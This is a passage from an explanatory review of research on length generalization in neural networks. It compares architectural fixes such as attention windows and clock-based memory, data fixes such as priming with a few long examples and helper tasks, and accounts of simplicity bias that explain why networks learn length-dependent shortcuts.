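Duan and colleagues first looked at where an ordinary transformer directs its attention while it adds. Some heads followed the digits of the first number and others those of the second, moving along one digit at a time. This pattern was right but broke down beyond the training length, so they tried to extend it.

Their first tool was *windowed attention*. Before turning its attention scores into weights, the network adds a fixed table to them, with 0 for permitted pairs of tokens and minus infinity for all others, so forbidden pairs get a weight of zero. For addition, the researchers interleaved the digits of the two numbers so that each column's digits were adjacent. While writing an answer digit, the network could attend only to the matching column, the tokens immediately around that column and its own most recent output.

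The second tool was *cyclic position indexing*, which replaces a token's position i with i mod T. With T = 3, the positions run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on, so even the hundredth token has an index that appeared in training.

They trained these networks on numbers of about six digits. Accuracy on addition was:

| Network | 6 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
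| With window | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With window and cyclic positions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With window and no positional encoding | 99.95% | 99.81% | 99.76% | 99.35% |
| With calibration (described below) | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The second row shows that directing the network's attention to the right digits isn't enough if their positions still have unfamiliar encodings. For parity with the running parity written out, the window alone raised accuracy at the training length from 29% to 100%, and kept it there for numbers ten times as long. Anil and colleagues likewise found that masking irrelevant bits solved their version of the task.

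In both cases the researchers drew the window by hand. *Attention bias calibration* derives it from what a network has already learned:

1. Train an ordinary transformer until it is nearly perfect at the training lengths.
2. Run it on a sample of training inputs and average the attention scores of each head in its last layer. This gives a grid with one row per output token and one column per input token.
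3. Average the scores along straight lines through the grid: diagonals in both directions, and verticals. A diagonal means that attention moves along with the output, while a vertical means that it stays on one token.
4. Keep the lines that stand out strongly, extend them to the size of a longer problem, and set everything else to minus infinity.
5. Train a new network on the same short examples, with this grid added to its attention scores.

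The method doesn't need interleaved digits, and the second round of training takes between a hundredth and a tenth as long as the first. The method also worked perfectly up to 60 digits for adding one to a number and for multiplying by a single digit. It can't solve parity, because the first network never fits the short examples. Duan and colleagues do not expect it to work in its present form on the more complex tasks given to large language models.

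### A memory that reports matches but not positions

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) gives a broader account of what a network should not be able to read. It distinguishes a *coordinate*, such as a position, count or distance, from a *coincidence*, meaning whether two things are the same. Longer inputs keep producing new coordinate values, and short examples do not determine how the network responds to them. A coincidence has the same two possible values, yes and no, at every length.

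To reverse a string, one learner could store each symbol under its position, but after training on strings of up to 40 symbols, the label "position 41" would be new to it. Another could move a counter up by one for each symbol it reads and down by one for each symbol it writes. Before writing each symbol, it would retrieve the one it stored when the counter last had its current value, without access to the value itself. He and Wu count eight different situations that this second learner can encounter, all of which occur in strings of one or two symbols.

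They built a machine around such counters, which they call clocks, modelled on the brain's navigation system. Each clock consists of rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 states that turn together, so it returns to its starting state after 2,310 steps. A small recurrent network, the controller, moves three of these clocks forwards or backwards or resets them to zero. At every step it stores a record. It can retrieve the latest record made when one clock's reading matched the current reading of the same or another clock, plus or minus a small fixed offset. It never receives the readings themselves. He and Wu designed the memory and trained only the controller.

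They trained the machine on 15 tasks from an existing benchmark, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested it at every length from 41 to 500. A run counted as fitting if it was at least 99% correct on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols, and as extrapolating if its average score on the longer inputs was also at least 99%.

| Network | Runs | Runs that fitted | Runs that fitted and extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
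| Machine with clocks | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 45 | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 90 | 19 | 0 |

The machine had up to six attempts per run, compared with three for the other networks. The extra attempts probably helped it fit more often, but they don't obviously explain why its fitted runs extrapolated so much more often. The machine also solved a wider range of tasks, including string reversal, duplication and binary addition, whereas all 12 LSTM successes were on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory.

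The results in the transformer row count against the simplest version of the architectural view. None of these transformers had an absolute positional encoding. Half used rotary encodings, which make attention depend on relative distance, and half had no positional encoding. A distance is still a coordinate in He and Wu's sense, since longer inputs contain longer distances. A transformer that generates text can also infer position without an encoding, because each token can attend only to earlier ones.

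Further experiments tested whether excluding length was responsible. In one, the researchers blurred the matching, so that the machine retrieved a mixture of records from nearby readings. Every run still fitted the training lengths, but at length 500 accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the tasks that rely on stored records. In another, they gave the controller the number of the current step. All three runs on modular arithmetic came to depend on it, and their accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. The runs on reversal, duplication and stack manipulation barely used the step number and kept perfect accuracy. Excluding length therefore prevents some failures, but networks with access to it do not always come to depend on it.

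The exclusion is also incomplete, because a controller with spare states can use them to count. He and Wu prove that if the correct procedure needs k states, a controller with (m + 2)k states can follow it on every input of up to m symbols and give a wrong answer at length m + 1. Similarly, when they trained the machine on binary sums of at most ten symbols, it fitted those sums but made mistakes on longer ones.

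The clocks impose their own limit because they repeat every 2,310 readings. When a machine with a range of R symbols reverses a longer string of n random bits, its expected accuracy is (R + ½(n − R))/n. The measured accuracy was within 0.27 percentage points of this on average. The limit comes from the memory, not the learned rule, so a designer can change it after training. With rings of 11 to 23 states, machines trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without an error.

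### How much of the task the design already contains

Designing Duan and colleagues' window requires knowing how to add, because the window marks the digits that matter for each answer digit. That is a large part of the algorithm, so the network has to learn little more than a table of 200 cases, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. The same objection applies to the other designs. Relative distances suit addition, but multiplication needed its own encoding. For remainders after division by 101, a designer might supply positions that repeat every four columns, but only after working out that the columns' contributions repeat in the cycle 1, 10, 100, 91. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* describes many existing techniques as "fragile and even ad-hoc", tied to particular problems in particular formats.

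Some built-in assumption is unavoidable, so the only possible objection is that these are too narrow. A bias would be general if designers fixed it before knowing the task and it then helped with tasks they did not choose. Attention bias calibration partly meets this standard. It learns from short examples which tokens matter, and its only built-in assumption is that the pattern continues in a straight line. But Duan and colleagues set its thresholds by experiment and tested it on very few tasks.

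A general bias should also allow a model to learn tasks in which length or position matters, such as copying names into a ten-character field. A network that could not represent a length cap could not learn this task. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* likewise warns that its own encodings may reduce the range of functions a model can express.

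He and Wu's machine comes closest to meeting these conditions. It used the same design and training schedule for all 15 tasks, and its designers chose which runs to keep without looking at longer inputs. With unlimited clocks, it can compute anything that a multi-tape Turing machine can compute at one step per input symbol. That includes capped copying, although the controller would need extra states to count to ten. A length-related rule of this kind is therefore possible but requires a more complex controller, so the machine's bias is partly a bias toward simpler controllers.

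He and Wu's general design principle is that the memory should grow with the input while the learned rule reads only things that take finitely many values. But all their tasks are exact operations on strings of symbols, so the results don't show whether the principle would help with ordinary text. The machine also solved only nine of the 15 tasks. It never fitted bracketed arithmetic or equations, even though He and Wu hand-wrote controllers that solve both with one clock. It also didn't fit the benchmark's sorting task, which has five kinds of symbol. Their procedure for sorting k kinds of symbol needs k − 1 separate counts, and in follow-up experiments no machine with fewer than k − 1 clocks fitted even the short examples. With k − 1 clocks, training found a machine that sorted perfectly at every length they tested. The designer therefore still has to know roughly how many things the machine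 must count.

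## The view that the training data must break the tie

Training doesn't rule out truncated addition or capped copying because nothing in the data penalizes a rule for depending on length, so the direct remedy is to change the data. A single correct answer to 5712 + 1455 contradicts truncated addition, regardless of the network's architecture or the rules it tends to learn. This remedy doesn't require choosing a measure of simplicity or building knowledge of columns into the attention mechanism.

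More data of the same kind doesn't help. Yang and colleagues repeated their experiments on 100 regular languages with 100,000 strings per language instead of 10,000, still at most 50 symbols long. Transformers again generalized to longer strings on the languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the others. Longer training on the same lengths can make performance on longer texts worse. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained in the usual way at a fixed context length did best on longer texts after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps, and then got worse. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on RULER, a set of long-text tests, but accuracy later dropped to almost half of that peak. The paper's hypothesis is that the models overfit to the training length. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training,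 reduced the problem substantially.

### Varied lengths and the positional shortcut

A mild change to the data is to vary the lengths more. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, worked out why this can help, using a task small enough to analyse mathematically. Each training sequence has this form:

ℓ filler tokens, trigger, answer, ℓ filler tokens, trigger, ?

The network has to repeat the answer, which is the token that followed the trigger the first time. An induction head finds the earlier trigger and copies the next token. But the two stretches of filler are always equally long, so the network can also locate the answer by position alone. If the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 = (T + 1)/2. With three filler tokens in each stretch, the network can learn "at position 9, copy position 5" and ignore the trigger.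 This rule fails when the stretches differ in length. With one filler token in the first stretch and five in the second, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3.

The model is a one-layer transformer. Its input at each position consists of the position, the token there and the token before it. Kawata and colleagues train it with one large step of gradient descent on its output weights and then one on its attention weights. The resulting attention is a mixture of both mechanisms. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ, their strengths are roughly proportional to:

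shortcut for filler length ℓ: q(ℓ)/ℓ

induction head: Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ, summed over all filler lengths

Each filler length trains a shortcut of its own, because "at position 9, copy position 5" is no use when the second trigger is at position 11. The induction head is the same for all filler lengths, so every sequence strengthens it. The *max-sum ratio* compares the strongest shortcut with the induction head:

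R = max q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ

R is 1 with a single filler length and 0.27 with lengths 3 to 8 in equal shares. The critical value of R depends on the number of different trigger tokens, N, because the induction head has to learn each trigger separately, which divides its strength by N, while the shortcuts ignore which trigger it is. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns to copy correctly for every arrangement that fits in its context if R is below a threshold proportional to 1/N. The model fails on some arrangements if R is above a second threshold, also proportional to 1/N.

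The ratio also depends on which lengths are used. The six lengths from 13 to 18 give an R of 0.20, because 1/13 and 1/18 are closer together than 1/3 and 1/8. If the shortest length is 1 and all lengths are equally common, R falls only with the logarithm of the number of lengths, so that number would have to grow exponentially with N. Kawata and colleagues also calculate which mixture achieves R = 1/N with the least compute, assuming that the compute for a sequence grows with the square of its length. In this mixture, the share of each length from 1 to N is proportional to the length itself. For four triggers, the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Long sequences should therefore be the most common, whereas in collections such as MATH they are the rarest.

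In experiments, accuracy on unequal stretches rose as the researchers widened the range of filler lengths, and more triggers required a wider range. In many errors, the network copied the token at the midpoint, as predicted. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same change, but less sharply. The test sequences had new arrangements but total lengths seen in training, so these experiments don't measure length generalization directly. The experiments also used absolute positions, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts arise with relative positions.

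The shortcut still fits every example in the varied training data, because the two stretches are equal in all of them. Varying the lengths only makes the shortcut weaker than the induction head. The remedy therefore depends on the network having a mechanism that examples of every length can train. Mixing lengths has no such advantage where transformers share little between lengths, as in the modular addition experiments of *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*.

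### A few long examples

Long examples contradict a length-related rule, and a few can be enough to rule it out. Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three. Even with relative encodings, accuracy was zero when the first number had six digits. They then made 50 of the 5,000 first numbers in the training set 35 digits long, a method they call *train set priming*. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at 35 digits and stayed there at five. Training on short numbers before long ones required 1,000 long numbers, and the network lost its ability to multiply the short ones.

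Training paired the 50 numbers with new random multipliers on each pass, so over 1,500 passes the network saw tens of thousands of different long multiplications. But it still saw only 50 of the 9 × 10³⁴ numbers with 35 digits.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* explains why even a few long training examples make a qualitative difference. A network trained only on three-digit sums can ignore later digits, but once the data include a few five-digit sums, it has to process those digits or memorize each long sum as an exception. Each exception adds to what it must memorize, while a general method stays the same size. This would explain why priming, or adding a few long examples to the training data, did not produce generalization with fewer than 25 long numbers. The number needed also grew slowly with the size of the training set,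 from 30 for 1,000 training numbers to 100 for 100,000.

However, the primed networks succeeded only at lengths that were in the training data:

| Long numbers in the training set | Longer numbers the network could multiply |
|---|---|
| 50 numbers, all with 35 digits | 35 digits only |
| Even lengths only | Even lengths only |
| 500 numbers, covering all lengths from 6 to 35 | All lengths from 6 to 35, with over 95% accuracy |

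A network that can multiply numbers with 5 or 35 digits but not 20 has not learned a length-agnostic rule. The number format may be partly responsible. Each number starts at the left and has padding after it, so the last digit of a 20-digit number is in a position where no training number ended. The short examples helped the network learn to multiply the long numbers, since 500 long numbers would be far too few to learn from by themselves. But they helped only with the lengths that the researchers had included in training.

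Priming also works outside arithmetic. In *Reconstructing conformal field theoretical compositions with Transformers* (2026), transformers learned to identify the components of composite physical theories. The measure of size was the central charge, which is the sum of the components' central charges. Adding theories with charges from 50 to 100, equal to 1% of the training set, gave about 97% accuracy in that range.

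### Longer examples of a related task

Sometimes long examples exist only for a similar task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers on several tasks at once, with short examples of a main task and longer examples of one or two helper tasks:

| Main task | Longest main example | Helper task | Longest helper example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
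| Addition | 16 digits | Adding without carries; marking the carries | 32 digits |
| Copying | 16 characters | Finding what follows a given piece of text | 32 characters |
| Reversing text and switching its case | 16 characters | Each of the two separately | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

Networks trained only on a main task failed on inputs longer than those in training. When they also trained on a helper task with longer inputs, the best runs often did well on the main task up to about the helper's maximum length, but accuracy on addition was low again beyond it. Practice with later positions does not fully explain the improvement, because addition did not improve when the helper task was to copy the first of two numbers, in the same format as addition.

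Long subtractions don't contradict a rule that adds only the first 16 digits, so they help only if the network uses the same mechanism for both tasks. There is some evidence that it does. Disabling attention heads one at a time showed which ones each task needed. At points in training where addition and subtraction relied on more similar heads, performance on long additions was closer to performance on long subtractions. This correlation doesn't prove that sharing heads caused the improvement.

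The benefit was also unreliable. Five runs with the same data but different starting weights gave very different results, and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. The data alone therefore did not determine the rule. Helper tasks worked best when the maximum lengths of the two tasks were within a factor of two.

### What pretraining changes

General text can also act as a helper task. Cai, Lee and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on addition and maze problems. Later versions generalized to longer problems, although before fine-tuning the model could not do the addition task and had never seen the maze symbols.

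Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, asked whether pretraining also removes the limits that the C-RASP framework predicts. In their retrieval tasks, a model had to return the symbol just left or right of a given symbol, using its first or last occurrence if there were several. In their copying tasks, it had to copy a sequence forwards or backwards, with or without repeated symbols. In theory, direction doesn't affect whether a task has a C-RASP program. Retrieval at the last of several occurrences and copying with repeats have none, while the other tasks do.

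Pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion weights did not follow these predictions. They did better on tasks that ran rightwards or forwards than on those that ran leftwards or backwards. On inputs of up to 50 symbols, they were almost perfect at copying strings with repeated symbols, a task with no C-RASP program, but did poorly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which has one. Copying problems appeared on longer text. When the models copied meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens, nearly all their errors began after a token with several possible continuations.

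The researchers then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. The difference between directions largely disappeared. Accuracy stayed perfect on every task with a C-RASP program and fell on every task without one. Pretraining had changed which tasks were easy to elicit but had not supplied a length-agnostic rule where the theory predicts that transformers fail to learn one. This part of the study used only one old model.

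Newer and larger models still have trouble copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings of 128 to about 4,000 symbols with many repeated passages. Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%, although every string fitted easily into the models' context windows. The models also made errors when they converted lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python code.

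Wen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to copy random strings of 1 to 100 symbols. When the two symbols were equally common in training, the networks copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common. They had probably learned to find their place by matching nearby symbols, which repetition makes unreliable. Training on unbalanced strings removed this reliance and made them almost perfect on every kind of string tested within that range of lengths. But they still depended on length, and failed on longer strings whichever of four standard ways of handling position they used.

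In the same study, changing the architecture helped more. Qwen3-8B still made copying errors after the researchers fine-tuned it on unbalanced strings. They also fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights whose positional encoding gives each token a row and a column, so that a symbol and its copy share a column at any length. That model was almost perfect on strings with a complicated repeating structure. The two models also had different pretraining, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference.

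Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items and measured the limit up to which each was usually exactly right. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across release years, the median grew by a factor of 1.6, while context windows grew by a factor of about 80. In 77 models tested with and without written reasoning, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

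Like the failed helper task, these figures suggest that long inputs help little unless they require the model to use the relevant procedure. Training on long counting problems could still work, because ordinary long texts rarely require an exact count of identical items and so don't test it.

### When all the necessary facts are in the data

Column addition requires only 200 facts, one for each combination of two digits and an incoming carry, and all 200 occur in sums of two-digit numbers. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 such sums, but they still failed on three-digit numbers. The failure had several causes, and each needed different examples to fix.

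Changing the layout of the sums was enough to make a network with absolute positions fail. It got 92% of sums right in the format 49+07=056, but 0.08% when the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. Training on both formats raised accuracy in the second to 44% but lowered it in the first to 59%. Simplified versions of several encodings designed for arithmetic did not solve the problem when the training data lacked the second format.

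The next error was in the hundreds digit. In the training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, because it is the carry from the tens. The networks still treated it as only a carry when the numbers being added also had hundreds digits. Duplicating existing examples made almost no difference. Examples aimed at this error raised the share of answers with the first two digits right from at most 4% to between 31% and 69%, depending on the type of sum. But fewer than 5% of answers were entirely right, because the later digits were usually wrong.

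Shintani then compared different additions to the training data, all of the same size and starting from the same partly repaired network:

| Added examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits together with the correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

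The last kind of example raised accuracy to between 72% and 75% in a larger, two-layer network. When the first two digits were right but the answer was wrong, the mistake was nearly always in the tens digit alone. That digit tended to be too low when there was no carry into the hundreds and too high when there was one. In a separate experiment, examples aimed at these errors gave 82% accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands, compared with 66% for a control.

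A supporter of better data can blame the original failure on the training set. The two-digit sums contained all 200 facts but did not show that those facts also apply to a new column. They were also misleading, because every number had the same layout and the hundreds digit always equalled the carry. Even so, the repairs required someone to diagnose each wrong rule and write examples that contradicted it, and the networks still made many mistakes only one digit beyond the original training length. These networks had only one or two layers, so larger ones might need less help.

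### Do long examples only move the boundary?

A rule that fails at 36 digits still fits the data after priming up to 35, just as a rule that fails at six did before priming. The experiments give this objection some support. Priming with even lengths did not help with odd ones, and helper tasks improved addition only up to about their own maximum length.

One reply is that a boundary does no harm if it lies beyond any length people use. Veitsman and colleagues note that larger training contexts should push it outwards, and leave open whether length generalization will matter for models trained on very long inputs. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* accepts this argument in principle but says it is hard to know how much data would be enough. In its experiments, the number of examples transformers needed grew quickly with length and also depended on the format. For addition modulo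 5 with a maximum length of 20, transformers needed about 1,700 examples when they wrote the running totals after reading the whole input, but 2 million when they had to give each total as they read the corresponding number.

Training on a length doesn't guarantee success at that length. Guo and colleagues trained transformers with several standard positional encodings to copy strings, and all of them lost accuracy on repetitive strings with lengths near, but still within, the training limit.

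Another reply is that a model can extend its own range by training on its own answers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), transformers learned to track how a series of actions changes a state. In the easier tasks, where exactly one action leads from any state to any other, training on short problems gave nearly perfect accuracy on much longer ones. In the harder tasks, accuracy extended only to a fixed multiple of the training length. The researchers then had the model solve problems twice as long as those it had trained on, and trained it on its answers. Each round increased the length it could handle, and after several rounds it did as well as on the easier tasks. This method removes the need for people to supply long examples, but the model must already be reliable somewhat beyond the lengths it has trained on, because a network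 that truncates every longer sum would be training on truncated answers.

The boundary can also disappear if moving it makes the wrong rule harder to learn. For parity, raising the cutoff from 10 to 100 enlarges the smallest capped automaton from 21 states to 201, while the intended automaton still has two. A learner that prefers small automata will therefore favor the intended rule more strongly as the training examples get longer. Theorems about sufficient training length rely on a preference or limit of this kind. Jelassi and colleagues' networks learned to multiply at every even length without learning the odd lengths in between, so they had no such preference, or only a weak one.

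## Is the length-agnostic rule the simpler one?

A learner that prefers small automata needs only a handful of examples to learn the intended rule for parity. Designers could leave the choice of rule to the learner if this were true for every task and every measure of simplicity. But if the intended rule is the more complex one by the measure that training follows, a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong rule, and something else, such as the architecture, has to prevent that.

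### Polynomial degree

Ranking the parity rules by polynomial degree reverses their order. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, with −1 replacing the one in earlier examples, every rule on a fixed number of bits can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of distinct bits. The rule's degree is the number of bits in its longest product, so parity of three bits, x₁x₂x₃, has degree 3.

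Now suppose that x₃ is 1 in every training example. The rules x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂ agree on all the examples, and so does any rule of the form:

x₁x₂x₃ + (1 − x₃) × anything

A learner that prefers low degree chooses x₁x₂ and drops x₃, just as truncated addition drops the fourth digit.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study which networks have this preference. They compare rules by *degree profile*, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. The rule with the smaller number at the first degree where two profiles differ counts as simpler. Exactly one rule that fits the training data has the lowest profile, and they call it the *min-degree interpolator*.

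They prove that a *random features model* learns this rule when the network is very wide, the input has many bits and only a few of those bits matter. The hidden units have fixed random weights, and training adjusts only how the output combines them. With d input bits, a product of k bits has a squared coefficient of only around 1/dᵏ in each hidden unit, so the squared output weights must add up to at least about dᵏ to reproduce it. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution that fits the training data with the smallest weights, so it avoids long products wherever shorter ones fit.

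Transformers behaved similarly in experiments on 15-bit strings. In one, the target was x₁x₂, and the training data left out every string in which both bits were −1. The network learned a rule very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is right for the three combinations in the data but gives −3 instead of 1 for the missing one. In another, the target was a sum of products of three neighbouring bits, with the bits arranged in a ring so that the rule looked the same from every starting point. The training data left out strings that began with three −1s. The network replaced only the product of those three bits with shorter terms, which broke the symmetry, though many people would call the symmetric rule simpler.

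The same preference would prevent length generalization on parity. Abbe and colleagues consider training on n-bit strings with at most r copies of −1, and prove that exactly one rule of degree r or lower fits them. Full parity has degree n, the highest possible, so the lower-degree rule is simpler whenever r is below n. They also prove that this rule fails on the remaining strings, with a squared test error larger than the square of the binomial coefficient C(n − 1, r). For n = 15 and r = 10, this bound is more than a million, although the right answers are all 1 or −1.

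An ordinary feed-forward network, which has no attention, showed the preference only partly. As r fell from 15 to 6, weight in the learned rule gradually shifted from the product of all 15 bits to shorter products.

### A counterexample and a reply

The task in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* of checking for 20 ones, with the last five bits constant in training, is a counterexample to this theory. With bits written as 0 and 1, the min-degree interpolator is:

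x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅ − 14

This gives 1 if the first 15 bits are all ones and 0 if exactly one of them is a zero, which covers every training string. It also wrongly gives 1 when the only zero is among the last five bits. The transformer got all such strings right, but *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports that feed-forward networks do not, so the result depends on the architecture.

In an extended version of their study, Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a "boundary case" that arises when nearly every bit of the input affects the answer. They trained transformers on the product of four bits, one of which was always 1 in training. With no other bits in the input, the transformers learned almost the full product. When the researchers added a few irrelevant bits, the transformers left out the fixed bit and learned the product of the other three.

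This reply works for tasks in which most of the input is irrelevant. But studies of length generalization usually use tasks such as addition and copying, in which every digit or symbol matters.

Abbe and colleagues also found that the preference can depend on where the bits are. They used causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in most language models. The task was to multiply two of 16 bits, one of which was always 1 in training. In this table, 1 means that the network learned the intended product, and 0 that it ignored the constant bit:

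| Relevant bits | Constant bit | No positional encoding | With positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.01 |

A value of 0.55 matches neither rule. When the first bit is −1, the intended answer is the second bit with its sign reversed, and the min-degree answer is the second bit itself. The network's output was −0.10 times the second bit, which is close to zero. All four versions of the task are equally complex when measured by degree, so degree alone can't explain why the network's behavior differs between them.

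### How the positional encoding changes what counts as low degree

The degree of a rule depends on the components a network builds it from, which differ between architectures. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* proves this for several simplified models.

When the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ equals 1 throughout training, an ordinary random features model learns 4x₁ + 3. The network learns the intended rule if it instead receives only the combination u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, not the separate bits. The two possible training inputs then give u = 1.4 with answer 7 and u = −0.2 with answer −1, and the only straight line through both points is 5u, which equals 4x₁ + 3x₂. (The published example also gives the network 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂. With both combinations, the preferred rule by the paper's definition would be 4x₁ + 3 again, and leaving out the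 second one fixes the example.) However, the designer has to know that the coefficients have a ratio of 4 to 3 in order to choose u.

Positional encodings can have the same effect with less knowledge of the answer. The paper analyses a stripped-down attention layer whose attention depends only on positions. For an input of size n, the output is a weighted sum of its bits:

output = A(1, n)x₁ + A(2, n)x₂ + … + A(n, n)xₙ

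Suppose the task is to return the second-to-last bit. With an absolute encoding, each pair of position and size is in effect a separate term. A rule that works up to size 10 needs nine terms, one for each size from 2 to 10. A rule that works up to size 3 and then returns zero needs only two, so the length-related rule is simpler.

With a relative encoding, A depends only on the distance n − i. A single term for "one place back" covers every size, and no combination of terms gives a rule that stops working after size 3. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* proves that gradient descent selects the lowest-degree rule in both cases, but the terms available to build the rule differ. The relative version generalizes to longer inputs if and only if every distance the target uses appears in the training data.

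These linear models are far simpler than a working transformer, but they suggest that the simplicity view and the architectural view overlap. In both cases the learner chooses the simpler rule, as the simplicity view holds, but the designer's choice of encoding determines which rule is simpler. Anyone who relies on a preference for simplicity therefore has to specify the architecture.

### A list of two strings

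A shortcut can be simpler even in an ordinary description language. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the example of a rule that accepts strings of n zeros followed by n ones, for any n of at least 1. Suppose the training set contains every binary string of up to four bits. Only two of them should be accepted, so this lookup rule fits:

accept 01 and 0011, and reject everything else

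A rule that only lists two short strings wrongly rejects 000111, but it could easily take less space to write down than a rule that checks the order of the symbols and compares how many there are of each. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and has a shorter description than the intended rule. Their definition works with any measure of description length that allows at most 2ᵏ rules of k bits or fewer.

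The list has to grow with the maximum training length L, while the intended rule stays the same:

| L | Strings in the list | Total bits in those strings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 30 |
| 28 | 14 | 210 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,550 |

If the intended rule takes 200 bits, it becomes shorter than the list at L = 28. Other shortcuts may still fit and be shorter than the intended rule at larger L, but fewer than 2²⁰⁰ rules have a description below 200 bits. The counting argument of Huang and colleagues therefore applies here too, and the intended rule is the shortest that fits once L is large enough.

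One of this argument's two conditions is that the intended rule has a finite description in the chosen measure. The rule for this task has none if the measure is the number of automaton states, because an automaton that compares the two blocks has to count the zeros and needs more states for every additional zero. A learner that prefers small automata will therefore choose a length-related rule for this task at every L, although it learns parity from six examples.

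C-RASP, which is based on counting, reverses the ranking. Parity has no C-RASP program that works at all lengths, but this task has a short one. The program counts the zeros, the ones, and the zeros that come after a one. It accepts the string if the first two counts are equal and above zero and the third is zero.

The other condition is that every shortcut fails at some length in the training data. A second example by Yang and colleagues violates it. The task is to decide whether two marked nodes in a network lie on opposite sides of the same ring. In every negative training example, the two nodes are on separate rings, so checking whether they are connected gives the right answer for all the training examples, however large the rings are. This check is also shorter than the intended rule, which has to measure distances. Adding a negative example with both nodes close together on a single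 ring would rule out the shortcut, but adding larger rings would not.

### How many examples it takes

The number of examples can also determine which rule gives the shorter description overall. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, point out that, of the two costs in minimum description length, only the cost of correcting the rule's errors grows with the number of examples, N. A longer but more accurate rule therefore becomes the better choice when

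N > (extra length of the rule) / (bits it saves per example)

They tested this on images of coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell small digits from large ones, and colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than shape. They used the formula to predict how much data the network would need to switch from colour to shape. They made similar predictions for other pairs of clues, and across all the experiments the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

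A length-related rule such as capped copying makes no errors on short examples, so the intended rule saves no bits on them. If the intended rule has a longer description, no number of short examples can make up for it. Suppose, though, that 1% of the examples are longer and that correcting the length-related rule's error on each takes 10 bits. The intended rule then saves an average of 0.1 bits per example, which offsets 1,000 extra bits of description after 10,000 examples. This would explain why a few long examples can have such a large effect, as in train set priming.

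It is unknown whether the numbers carry over from images to sequences, and the shortcuts in the image experiments did not perfectly fit the training data. Marty and colleagues also measured each rule's length by how quickly the network learned it from examples, so their measure, like Kharitonov and Chaabouni's, requires training the network first.

More data sometimes made things worse. In some experiments, small watermarks in the images predicted the answer better than the digit's shape, but the network had to memorize many separate patterns to use them. The network relied mainly on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data it switched to the watermarks, which would be useless in images without them.

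### Rules that read too much

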